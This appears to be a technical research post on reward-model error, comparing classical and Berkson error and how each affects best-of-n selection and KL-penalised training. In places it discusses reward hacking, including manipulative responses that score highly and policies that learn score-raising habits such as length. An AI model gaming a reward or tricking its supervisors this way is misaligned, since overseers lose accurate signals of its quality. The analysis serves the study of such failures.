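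Reaching these limits can take many responses. Gui and colleagues simulated contests with up to 512 responses, using Student t errors with different degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees mean a heavier tail. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the winner's average true value rose and then fell at all six correlations between score and value that they tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 responses, although the theorem guarantees that it will eventually return to the average.

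Testing best-of-n at small n can't rule out a fall in true value at larger n. If two calibration curves differ only among the top fraction δ of scores, the winners' average true values differ by at most nδ times the range of V. A flaw confined to the top 1 in 100,000 scores could therefore change the best-of-64 average by at most 0.064% of that range, which almost any experiment would miss, but it could change the best-of-100,000 average much more.

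### An older result in Bayesian statistics

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical post that first set out the proof of the threshold theorem, reports that its results had not been found elsewhere in the literature. Bayesian statisticians already knew the phenomenon from studying what to believe about an unknown quantity when a measurement conflicts with their prior beliefs. Dawid's *Posterior expectations for large observations* (1973) gave conditions on the prior and the error under which an extreme observation loses its influence. O’Hagan and Pericchi's *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* reviews the proofs that followed, starting with a single observation of a single unknown. That case is the classical model if V is the unknown and U is the observation.

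The new theorem differs in that it averages over all scores above a threshold and has an explicit condition on the two tails. But its main idea, that heavy-tailed error makes an extreme reading uninformative, is decades older.

Statisticians usually welcome this behaviour. If a thermometer reads 400 degrees in a living room, it is sensible to ignore the reading and keep one's prior belief about the temperature. Best-of-n instead searches for the most extreme reading and acts on it.

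### Is the error really independent of the true value?

All these results assume that X is independent of V. The reviewer Vanessa Kosoy objected that a proxy works in ordinary situations and fails in others, and gave two examples. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike dummies. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

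Both examples describe a change in the population of responses, and best-of-n does not change that population. But it can still select bad responses if the base policy produces even a few manipulative ones. Suppose one response in 1,000 is manipulative, with a true value of −5 and a reward model score of 10, which is higher than any non-manipulative response scores. If n is large enough, best-of-n will almost always pick a manipulative response.

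If the error X is independent of the true value V, selecting responses with a score U of at least t can't lower the expected true value, so E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V]. A response worth v passes the threshold with probability P(X ≥ t − v), which never falls as v rises, so better responses are at least as likely to pass as worse ones. One reader of the original blog post complained that "catastrophic" was the wrong word for a result no worse than the starting point. The reply was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses a skill entirely but doesn't become worse than chance.

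Kwa and Thomas replied that they assumed independence to isolate one mechanism, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for noise. They agreed that failures in which pursuing one goal damages another are probably more important overall, but other researchers had already shown how those happen. They thought it more interesting that selection could fail even when value and error were unrelated.

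That is a good defence of the heavy-tailed theorem, which shows that selection can become useless even without any conflict between score and value. It is a weaker defence of the light-tailed results, which are reassuring only if independence holds. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge a conflict with the experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which gold reward fell under strong selection. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined had light-tailed scores, and light-tailed, independent error should have prevented the fall. They prefer the explanation that the errors depend on the true value, but allow that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails.

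The equation U = V + X holds for any score, because X can be defined as U − V. Another commenter objected that it suggests every score contains the true value plus some noise, whereas a bad reward model might have no connection with the true value outside familiar cases. That implication comes from the classical assumption that X is independent of V. Under this assumption Cov(U, V) = Var(V), so each extra point of true value adds one point to the score on average. If a score has no relation to the true value, Cov(U, V) is 0 and Cov(X, V) is −Var(V), so the error can't be classical.

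Kwa answered that the error term has a natural meaning when a score rewards something that has no value, such as a way of tricking the people who supervise the model, or when it leaves out something that has value. Tricks produce classical error if they are equally common among good and bad responses. But an omission produces Berkson error if the score captures one part of the true value perfectly and misses another, independent part, because the error is then independent of the score and correlated with the true value.

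## What selecting high scores yields under Berkson error

Suppose a reward model scores the accuracy of medical answers perfectly but ignores their clarity, and that accuracy and clarity are unrelated among the base policy's answers. Then V = U + B, where B is the value that clarity adds or takes away, with an average of zero. Since B is independent of U, the calibration curve is

m(u) = E[U + B | U = u] = u + E[B] = u.

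A response that scores 4 has an expected true value of 4. The designer doesn't need to shrink the score, know how common high scores are, or know anything about the tails of B except that they are light enough for B to have a mean. If B had a Cauchy distribution, for example, it would have no mean, and the expected true value would be undefined.

Mean independence is enough for this result. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* describes multiplicative Berkson error, in which a worker's true exposure is the assigned exposure times a random factor that averages 1. A reward model with this kind of error would still have m(4) = 4, but the true values of responses scoring 4 would be spread four times as widely as those of responses scoring 1.

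The corresponding condition for classical error is much less useful. *Generalized measurement error* calls a model classical if the error averages zero at every true value, which is weaker than independence. Suppose half of the responses are worth −1 and half are worth 1, and the errors are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 3 for the bad responses and 1 for the good ones. A score of 4 is then about 7.5 times as likely to come from a bad response, and m(4) is −0.76, below the population average of 0. Gui and colleagues prove that if V is bounded and normal errors are most variable at one particular true value, responses with extreme scores end up having that value. In one of their simulations where selection failed for this reason, the reward model still had a rank accuracy of 83%.

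### The best of 64 responses

Suppose the score U is standard normal. The table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.34 as the average highest score among 64 responses. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the same average and a standard deviation of about 0.45. Under Berkson error, the average true value of the highest-scoring response is therefore also 2.34.

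We can see the effect of B's tails by comparing a standard normal B with the heavy-tailed distribution from the previous section, which also has mean 0 and variance 1.

| | Normal B | Heavy-tailed B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's average true value | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Standard deviation of the winner's true value | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Distance from the score that contains half of the true values | 0.67 | 0.44 |
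| Chance that the winner is worth less than 0 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Chance that the winner is worth less than −2 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 390 |

With heavy-tailed B, most true values are closer to the score than with normal B, but the occasional miss is much larger. A designer who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either reward model, but one who worries about disasters should prefer normal B, because selected outputs with very low true values are about a hundred times as common with heavy-tailed B. Choosing a higher score helps less than one might hope. At a score of 4, the chance of a true value below 0 is about 1 in 32,000 with normal B and 1 in 320 with heavy-tailed B.

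Selecting the highest score also misses good responses. With normal B, the true values have a variance of 2, and a flawless reward model would pick a response worth 3.31 on average. Under Berkson error, the score is an unbiased forecast of the selected response's value, but that response is still worth 0.97 points less on average than the flawless model's pick, because the score doesn't include B.

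### Selection that acts only through the score

The same result holds for many other ways of using the scores. Suppose a new policy produces each response with w times its probability under the base policy, and w depends on the response only through its score. All responses that score 4 then become more or less common by the same factor, so the distribution of true values among them stays the same. Writing E for averages under the base policy, the new average true value is

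E[w(U)V] = E[w(U)m(U)].

This holds for any kind of error. Under Berkson error, m(U) = U, so the right-hand side is E[w(U)U], the average score after selection. The averages of U and V were also equal before selection, because B averages zero. The average gain in true value therefore equals the average gain in score.

Best-of-n fits this description. A response wins if the other n − 1 responses all score lower, which has probability F(u)^(n−1), where F(u) is the share of base-policy responses that score below u. Since any of the n responses could be the winner,

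w(u) = nF(u)^(n−1).

With n = 64, responses at the very top become 64 times as common, and nearly half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

The ideal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also fits. Write π₀ for the base policy, π for any other policy, and π\* for the policy that multiplies each base probability by e^(U/β) and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π\* into the training objective gives

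average score − β × KL(π, π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative, so the best choice is π = π\*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy as a prior and e^(U/β) as the evidence that updates it. If the scores are standard normal under the base policy, π\* raises their average from 0 to 1/β, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 1/(2β²) nats. When π\* matches the best-of-64 average of 2.34, its divergence is about 2.7 nats, compared with 3.2 for best-of-64, and the average true value is 2.34 under both methods.

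Under these conditions, sampling more responses can never lower the average true value of the selected response, because the expected top score can't fall as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which stronger selection on an imperfect reward must eventually make results worse, but they can't hold for best-of-n when m(u) = u.

### Why heavy tails do not cause a catastrophe

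The heavy-tail theorem of the previous section requires an error that is independent of the true value. Berkson error never meets this requirement unless it is constant. We can also check the theorem's conclusion directly. For responses above a threshold t,

E[V | U ≥ t] = E[U | U ≥ t] ≥ t,

so the average true value rises at least as fast as the threshold.

If the scores have a heavy upper tail, the true values have one too. Choose a number c large enough that B is at least −c half of the time. A response that scores above t + c then has at least an even chance of being worth more than t, so

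P(V > t) ≥ ½ P(U > t + c).

In the proof by Kwa and colleagues, the policies with huge average scores and almost no KL divergence also reweight responses by score alone. If the scores had the same distribution but the error were Berkson, the previous section's policy with an average score of 4 would have an average true value of 4 instead of almost zero.

The heavy tail could instead be in B alone, with light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy with a small KL divergence from the base policy can then raise the average score only slightly. Under Berkson error, the same limit applies to the average true value. The base policy still produces a few extraordinarily good or bad responses, but the designer can't tell from the score which they are.

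A very high score can also be evidence against Berkson error. Berkson error requires responses that score 10 to be worth 10 on average, which is impossible if no response can be worth more than 5. Heavy-tailed scores therefore rule out Berkson error whenever true value has an upper limit.

### The Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse

A designer can convert a reward model's classical error into Berkson error by replacing each raw score S with the posterior mean U = E[V | S], the average true value given that score. Smith and Winkler recommend ranking options by their posterior means instead of the raw estimates, which they call "disciplined skepticism" in *The Optimizer's Curse*. As with the survey respondents' best guesses, the remainder B = V − U averages zero at every value of U. The new score therefore has mean-independent Berkson error, and m(u) = u. In the previous section's normal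 example, a raw score of 4 becomes an adjusted score of 2.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post, gives a short proof that choosing the response with the highest posterior mean removes the disappointment. Once the designer has seen all the scores, the winner is fixed, and its expected true value is its posterior mean by definition. The expected difference between the two is therefore zero for every possible set of scores. The post also shows that no other rule makes better choices on average, because any other rule picks a response whose posterior mean, and therefore expected true value, is no higher.

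If every response has normal error with the same variance, adjusting the scores changes the forecast but keeps the responses in the same order. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values are standard normal. A response with a raw score of 3 and an error variance of 1 has a posterior mean of 1.5, while a response with a raw score of 4 and an error variance of 3 has a posterior mean of 1, so the designer should prefer the response with the lower raw score. Heavy-tailed error can also reverse the order, as the previous section showed.

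All this depends on a correct prior, meaning the right distribution of true values in the population. Suppose V and the error each have a variance of 1, but the designer believes the variance of V is 3. The designer will multiply raw scores by 0.75 instead of 0.5. A raw score of 4 becomes 3, although such responses are worth 2 on average, so the adjustment removes only half of the exaggeration. According to the 2019 post, this is probably the usual direction of the mistake, because people who are unsure about the true values tend to choose a prior that is too wide.

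*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a post about choosing which projects to fund, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic when the uncertainty is poorly understood. This objection is weaker for reward models because, unlike a funder, who can't observe a thousand comparable projects before choosing one, a designer can label a thousand responses and estimate m(u) directly. But only about ten of those responses will be in the top 1% of scores, where nearly half of best-of-64 winners fall. For higher scores, the designer has to rely on assumptions about the tails.

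### Calibration within each question

Best-of-n compares answers to the same question, so m(u) = u has to hold within each question. A reward model can be perfectly calibrated across all questions and still be useless for selection. In this invented example, the two questions are equally common, and so are the two scores for each question.

| | Possible scores | True value of every answer |
|---|---|---|
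| Easy question | 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Hard question | 1 or 2 | 1 |

Answers that score 3 are worth 3, and answers that score 1 are worth 1. Half of the answers that score 2 are worth 3 and half are worth 1, so their average is 2, and the calibration curve pooled across both questions is perfect. With a large n, the winners score 3 on the easy question and 2 on the hard one, so the average score rises from 2 to 2.5. The average true value stays at 2, because all the answers to a question are equally good.

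The proof above doesn't cover pooled questions, because selection then depends on the question as well as the score. An answer that scores 2 is almost never selected on the easy question but can be selected on the hard one. The KL-penalised policy has the same problem. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives this policy for one prompt at a time, and the constant Z differs between prompts, so answers with the same score on different prompts can get different multipliers.

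*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much a pooled figure can hide. In its experiment, GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Picking the top-scoring answer gave 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have given. The judge also gave many answers the same score, which added to the loss. Landesberg measured correlation, so the experiment doesn't test calibration directly.

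Gui and colleagues show that the average true value of best-of-n winners depends only on the average true value at each rank within a question, so a designer can forecast it without a separate calibration curve for every question. In the example, the higher-scoring answers to the two questions have an average score of 2.5 and an average true value of 2. Pooling answers by score hid this gap of 0.5.

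### When training changes which responses earn a score

Real policy training can treat responses with equal scores differently. Suppose the base policy's answers have an average score of 2, and at every score half of them are short and half are long. Short answers are worth one point more than their score, and long answers one point less. B is therefore 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the score, which makes it Berkson error, and the average true value is also 2.

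Now suppose training produces a policy whose answers all score 4, but 90% of them are long. Their average true value is

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2.

The score has risen by 2 points, but the average true value has risen by only 1.2. If selection had depended only on the score, half of the answers would still be short and the average true value would be 4. With errors of 3 points instead of 1, the average true value would have fallen from 2 to 1.6 while the score doubled.

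Training could plausibly have this effect because writing at length is a habit that a language model can apply to any question, whereas a better argument has to be found each time. In general, let w be the probability of a response under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The average of B under the new policy is E[wB], which equals Cov(w, B) because B averages zero under the base policy. Therefore

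gain in true value = gain in score + Cov(w, B).

The covariance is zero if w depends only on the score. It is negative if training favours overrated responses over others with the same score, as it does with the long answers.

The damage can remain even if the designer later returns to pure selection. Suppose half of the trained policy's answers that score 2 are long, while 90% of its answers that score 4 are long. If the designer runs best-of-n on this policy, selection depends only on the score, but the responses no longer come from the population on which the score was calibrated. A winner that scores 4 is worth 3.2 on average, so two extra points of score again add only 1.2 points of true value.

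More data from the base policy would not fix this, because the score was already calibrated there. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly argues that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the initial policy's responses will generally stop being the best fit as the policy changes, even with unlimited data. A reward model that captured how length affects value would have given the short and long answers different scores from the start.

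A low average error does not protect an optimiser either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs a case in which the outcome of a treatment rises steadily with the dose and then collapses just before the maximum. If the outcome peaks at 1 when the dose is 99% of the maximum, a straight line fitted to evenly spread doses has a mean squared error of only 0.003. The line predicts an outcome of 0.995 at the maximum dose, so an optimiser picks that dose, where the real outcome is 0. Bastani and colleagues describe the model as well calibrated because it is accurate overall. It fails the stricter condition m(u) = u, but only for the top 1% of predictions.

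They found the same problem in a more realistic simulation of assigning refugees to cities, which they designed so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method, which evaluated the assignments using a fitted model's predictions, estimated employment gains of around 60%.

A reward model can stay calibrated through some training against its scores. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a reward model that estimates the probability that a mathematics answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, froze it, and used it to train a small language model for 100 steps. On the answers the small model wrote during training, the average gap between the estimated probability and the actual frequency of correct answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that was built on the same underlying language model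 as the reward model but used ordinary next-word probabilities. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work for the company that built the reward model, found no sign that its scores drifted from the truth. The small model's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%.

The result was worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the initial model mostly failed. The reward model gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct. Training may not be the main cause of this gap, because they picked these problems for their mostly wrong answers, and even perfectly calibrated scores tend to be too high for responses picked for their low true value.

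## When the two models differ only in scale

Best-of-n selects the response with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Doubling every score, or transforming the scores in any other way that preserves their order, doesn't change which response is selected. If a classical and a Berkson reward model rank responses in the same order, best-of-n therefore selects the same response with either model, and only the score of that response differs.

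### A matched example

Suppose all the variables are normal with mean 0, and the true values under the base policy have variance 1. One reward model has classical error with variance 1. The other has Berkson error B, and its scores and B each have variance 0.5.

| | Classical | Berkson |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the true values | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the scores | 2 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between score and true value | 0.71 | 0.71 |
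| Score two standard deviations above the mean | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Expected true value at that score | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Average score of the best of 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| Average true value of the best of 64 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

A designer who takes scores at face value would expect 2.83 from the classical model's response but get 1.41 on average. With the Berkson model, the designer would expect 1.41 and get that on average.

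Halving the classical scores turns the first reward model into the second. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* gives a recipe for simulating Berkson error. When all means are zero, the recipe multiplies the true value by Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(B)), then adds independent normal noise with variance Var(U)Var(B) / (Var(U) + Var(B)). Here that gives V/2 plus noise with variance 0.25. Half of the classical score is V/2 + X/2, and X/2 is also independent normal noise with variance 0.25.

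The same holds for any jointly normal U and V with a positive correlation ρ. If V has mean μ and standard deviation σ, a response that scores z standard deviations above the average has an expected true value of μ + ρσz, and its true value varies around that with variance (1 − ρ²)σ². Neither quantity depends on the unit of the score. If we shift the scores so that their average is also μ, the error is classical when the scores have a standard deviation of σ/ρ and Berkson when they have a standard deviation of ρσ. Changing the unit can therefore turn one kind of error into the other. For jointly normal scores and values, the choice of error model affects how much the scores are expected to overstate the true values of the selected responses, but not how good those responses are.

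The match depends on equal correlations, not equal error variances. In Arslan's simulation, the noisy reading and the fitted values both had an error variance of about 0.5, but the noisy reading had a correlation of 0.82 with the true value and the fitted values had one of 0.71. Best-of-64 would therefore gain 1.92 on average with the noisy reading and 1.66 with the fitted values, even though the fitted values were better for estimating a regression slope.

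### Recalibrating any score

Replacing each score U with m(U), as in the previous section, turns any kind of error into mean-independent Berkson error, not just classical error. For example, the error in the ten invented responses A to J fits neither model, but replacing the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5 gives a new score that is right on average at every level. The true value minus the new score still isn't fully independent of the new score, since this difference is 0.5 or −0.5 at a score of 1.5 and −1, 0 or 1 at a score of 2.

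If m is increasing, the new scores rank the responses in the same order as the old ones, so best-of-n picks the same response. Recalibration therefore improves only the forecast.

Epidemiologists who make this substitution, as in the potassium example, then widen the uncertainty of their results to allow for errors in the fitted curve (*Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment*). A designer with only a few hundred labelled responses should do the same. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) shows how to recalibrate any model's predictions by fitting the best curve that never slopes downward. The recalibrated predictions match the average outcomes in the data used for fitting, and approximately match them in new data from the same population. The curve usually has flat steps, so responses with different raw scores can end up tied. A designer can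 break the ties with the raw score.

### When the calibration curve stops rising

With heavy-tailed classical error, the calibration curve can level off or fall at high scores. When it falls, no order-preserving change of scale can turn it into m(u) = u, so the two models imply different choices of response. In the earlier example with Student t errors, a designer who knew the curve would choose a response that scored 3 over one that scored 10.

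If the curve only levels off, as with Laplace error, the highest scores all predict about the same true value. Picking the highest-scoring response does no harm, but drawing more responses eventually stops helping.

Gui and colleagues prove that the average true value of best-of-n winners, plotted against n, can't have more turning points than the calibration curve. If the calibration curve rises to a single peak and then falls, the winners' average value does the same, unless it only rises or only falls. A designer can then stop increasing n as soon as one more response doesn't raise this average, because there is no second peak. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens describe agents whose performance is the sum of skill and noise. The average skill of the survivors can likewise rise and then fall as selection continues.

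Gui and colleagues tested how often real reward models fail on their highest-scoring responses, using 13 models, five tasks and 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the same programming task, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response. This suggests that severe failures are uncommon at small n. However, a calibration curve can fall a long way before the top responses become worse than average, and 32 responses provide little information about the top 1 in 1,000.

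### Unequal reliability

A single calibration curve treats all responses with the same score alike, even if the reward model scores some kinds of response much more accurately than others. Suppose true values are standard normal for both short factual answers and long essays, but the error variance is 0.25 for the factual answers and 4 for the essays. The reliability is then 0.8 for the factual answers and 0.2 for the essays.

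| | Score | Reliability | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Essay | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The essay scores 3 points more but is probably the worse response. If a designer draws 32 responses of each kind and keeps the one with the highest raw score, the selected response is an essay about 98% of the time, and the average true value of the selected response is just under 1. Selecting by expected true value instead raises that average to about 1.85.

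Pooling the two kinds of response and recalibrating with one curve would not recover this loss. The pooled curve gives 0.85 at a score of 2, 0.81 at 3 and 0.84 at 4, because essays are more common at higher scores. The recalibrated score would have mean-independent Berkson error, like the separately shrunk scores, but it would hardly distinguish responses that scored 2 from those that scored 4. Forecasts with Berkson error are right on average, but they can differ greatly in how useful they are for choosing the better response.

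Errors can also look heavy-tailed because some scores are more reliable than others. A Student t error is equivalent to a normal error whose variance differs at random across responses. A designer who knew each response's error variance could shrink each score by the right amount, and high scores with low error variance would again be good evidence of high value.

The right amount of shrinkage is hard to determine because most reward models output a single score without an estimate of its error variance. The designer would have to estimate reliability separately, for instance by comparing scores with trusted labels for each kind of response.

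The average true value may differ between the groups too. Suppose essays are worth 1 on average instead of 0, with the same variances. An essay that scores 5 then has an expected true value of 1 + 0.2 × (5 − 1) = 1.8, which is better than the factual answer's 1.6. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) warns that shrinkage methods can perform poorly if they wrongly assume precision is unrelated to true value. Its method lets the average and spread of true values depend on the precision of the estimate.

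### When the size of a score matters

The unit of the score also matters when a designer weighs scores against something else. In the matched example, moving from best-of-16 to best-of-64 raises the average true value and the average Berkson score by 0.41, but raises the average classical score by 0.82. If the 48 extra responses are worth generating only when they add more than 0.6 units of true value, a designer who relies on the classical scores will generate them by mistake, while one who relies on the Berkson scores will not.

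A KL penalty creates the same problem. Suppose the designer would give up one unit of true value to avoid one nat of divergence, and so sets β = 1. With the classical scores, the best policy for the penalised objective has an average score of 2, an average true value of 1 and a KL divergence of 1 nat. Its true value minus the penalty is 0, the same as the base policy's. With the Berkson scores, the best policy has an average true value of only 0.5, but its divergence is 0.25 nats, so the net gain is 0.25.

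Doubling β for the classical scores gives exactly the same policy as the Berkson scores. Designers usually try several values of β and compare the results, so a scale error that is the same for every question does little harm. Aouad and colleagues make such comparisons without training. They weight a pool of base-policy responses by the exponential of the scores, then compute the average gold reward and the KL divergence for the weighted pool.

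A single β can't correct for a unit that varies between questions. If scores are normal with a standard deviation of 2 on one question and 0.5 on another, the penalised policy's KL divergence from the base policy is 16 times as large on the first question. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences by scoring 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt. They replaced each score with the share of base-policy responses to the same prompt that score lower. In their experiments, this improved the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence for helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best existing methods for summarisation.

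Balashankar and colleagues call the new score "calibrated", but they don't mean that it equals the average true value. Without ties, it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any reward model, even one that assigns scores at random. Using it removes arbitrary differences of scale between questions, but the designer still needs trusted labels to find the average true value at each rank.

Nonlinear changes of scale can alter a penalised policy even more. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) compares an answer that beats a reference answer 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With β = 1 and ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, training multiplies the second answer's probability by about 10 relative to the first. If the reference answer is already good, people would see little difference between the two, and a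 learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

Wang and colleagues therefore use the logarithm of the probability of beating the reference, which reduces the factor to 1.01. Best-of-n would pick the same answers with either score. In their training experiments, the transformed scores gave higher win rates at a given KL divergence, according to judges separate from the reward model used in training.

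If V is 1 for an answer that beats the reference and 0 otherwise, and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, then the calibration curve m(U) is the probability of beating the reference, not this logarithm. For the two excellent answers, using the probability also gives a factor of about 1.01. But for answers that beat the reference 1% and 10% of the time, the logarithm gives a factor of 10 and the probability gives 1.09. The logarithm suits a designer who wants to sample from the base policy's good answers, while the probability suits one who wants to maximise the share of good answers minus the KL penalty.

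### Errors that only average zero

The previous section showed that selection can fail when the errors are normal but meet only the condition that they average zero at every true value. *Generalized measurement error* traces that condition to Pearson and Spearman.

A comment under the original blog post on catastrophic Goodhart gives a counterexample to the idea that light-tailed errors of this kind let the expected true value grow without limit. In the example, V is standard normal. X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise, so the reward model scores the best and worst sixths of the responses perfectly. The comment gives the limit of E[V | U ≥ t] as 0, but it appears to be 1.

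A response can reach a high score t in two ways. It can be worth t and have no error, which has a density proportional to e^(−t²/2). Or it can have a true value v between −1 and 1 and an error of t − v, which has a density that falls roughly like e^(−t²/8). For large t, the second explanation is overwhelmingly more probable. Among these overrated responses, the density of v is proportional to

e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(t − v)²/8),

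which is proportional to e^(tv/4 − 5v²/8). As t grows, the term tv/4 increasingly favours the top of the interval. A true value of 1 has 6.5 times the density of a true value of 0 at a score of 10, and 79 times at a score of 20. The expected true value therefore tends to 1. This agrees with the result by Gui and colleagues that independent normal error pushes a bounded true value to its maximum.

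The table compares this curve with the one for independent error, where X has a variance of 4 at every true value.

| Score | m(u), error only when V is between −1 and 1 | m(u), independent error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.00 |

The comment's main point still holds after the correction. The expected true value grows without limit under independent error but stays finite in the counterexample. It also approaches 1 too slowly to matter in practice, since scores above 10 occur only about once in 2 million responses. The best of 64 responses has an average true value of about 0.34 in the counterexample, compared with 1.05 under independent error.

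Removing the errors from the best responses made selection worse. Under independent error, excellent responses are sometimes overrated too, which helps them beat overrated mediocre ones. In the counterexample, a response worth 3 always scores 3, so an ordinary response with a large positive error can easily outscore it.

Under Berkson error, the average true value above any threshold is at least as high as the threshold, even if the error variance changes with the score. For example, if B has a variance of 4 for scores between −1 and 1 and is 0 for all other scores, the calibration curve is still m(u) = u. A designer can check that m(u) = u by averaging trusted labels at each score. For the same guarantee under classical error, the designer would need to know how the errors are spread at every true value, including among the mediocre responses that can supply most of the high scores.

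## Does training a reward model produce Berkson error?

Selecting high scores can't create Berkson error, so if reward models have it, it must come from training. A simple argument says that it does:

1. Training minimises a loss, and the loss is lowest when the score equals the average label given the information the model can use.
2. The average label equals the true value.
3. The trained model reaches this lowest-loss solution.
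4. Designers use the model on responses like those in its training data.

If all four premises hold, the score is the average true value given the model's information. Its error is then mean independent of the score, and m(u) = u. Hyslop and Imbens described this optimal prediction error in survey respondents, where it comes from the respondent's effort to answer well rather than from minimizing a loss function.

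### Training on ratings

The argument is clearest when people rate single responses and training minimises the squared difference between score and rating. Let Y be the rating, I the information about the prompt and response that the model can use, and f(I) the score. Then

E[(Y − f(I))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | I])²] + E[(f(I) − E[Y | I])²].

The cross term is zero because Y − E[Y | I] averages to zero for every value of I. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the score f(I), and the second is zero only if f(I) = E[Y | I]. If ratings are right on average for every response, E[Y | I] equals E[V | I], the best guess of the true value given I.

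A reward model receives the whole response, so one that could use everything in the text would make no errors. The remaining error B comes from what the network fails to extract, such as whether a cited study exists. The information it uses also includes the prompt, so the ideal score is right on average within each question, as best-of-n requires.

Real networks can't compute every function of the text. But the usual final layer is a weighted sum plus a constant, so the network can rescale or shift its scores. At the lowest loss, no rescaling or shift reduces the loss further, so the error is uncorrelated with the score. Mean independence requires a more flexible network. If the calibration curve m(u) differed from u, applying it to the scores would reduce the loss by E[(m(U) − U)²]. A network that can represent the corrected scores therefore has m(u) = u at its lowest loss.

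For answers labelled correct (1) or incorrect (0), engineers usually minimise a logarithmic loss instead. The prediction that minimises this loss is also the average label, which is the probability that the answer is correct.

### Why noisy ratings don't make noisy scores

A single rating has roughly classical error, because a tired or careless rater may rate any response too high or too low. One might expect a reward model trained on such ratings to inherit this error.

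Suppose answers of a certain kind are worth 3 points, and half of their ratings are 2 and half are 4. A designer who used one rating per answer as the score would be wrong by a point every time. A model fitted to 400 of these ratings gives all such answers a score close to 3, because the average of the ratings is within 0.1 of 3 about 95% of the time. The noise raises the training loss by an amount that no choice of scores can reduce. The rating is the outcome in this regression, and classical error in the outcome causes no bias. The mistake in one rating affects the score only to the extent that the network memorises it.

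### Comparisons calibrate probabilities, not values

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores, r₁ − r₂, into the probability that a judge prefers answer 1. Suppose a share p of judges prefers answer 1. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the gap is the predicted probability minus p, so the loss is lowest when the two are equal, which makes the fitted gap log(p / (1 − p)). The best predicted probability is still an average label, but each label is a vote, and the score gap is a nonlinear function of the average vote. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training recovers the preference probabilities if some set of scores can produce them, and otherwise recovers the closest approximation in KL divergence.

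Comparisons don't determine the zero of the reward scale for each prompt, so we have to choose one before m(u) = u can hold. The choice doesn't affect which answer best-of-n selects, and it cancels out of the KL-penalised policy when we normalise the probabilities.

The gaps between answers to the same prompt can also be wrong. Suppose true values are on a scale where judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the model can't distinguish pairs with a true gap of 0.5 from equally common pairs with a true gap of 3.5. Judges prefer the better answer 62% of the time in the first kind of pair and 97% in the second, or about 80% overall. The fitted gap is therefore log(0.797 / 0.203), or about 1.37, which is almost a third smaller than the average true gap of 2, even though the model's preference probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

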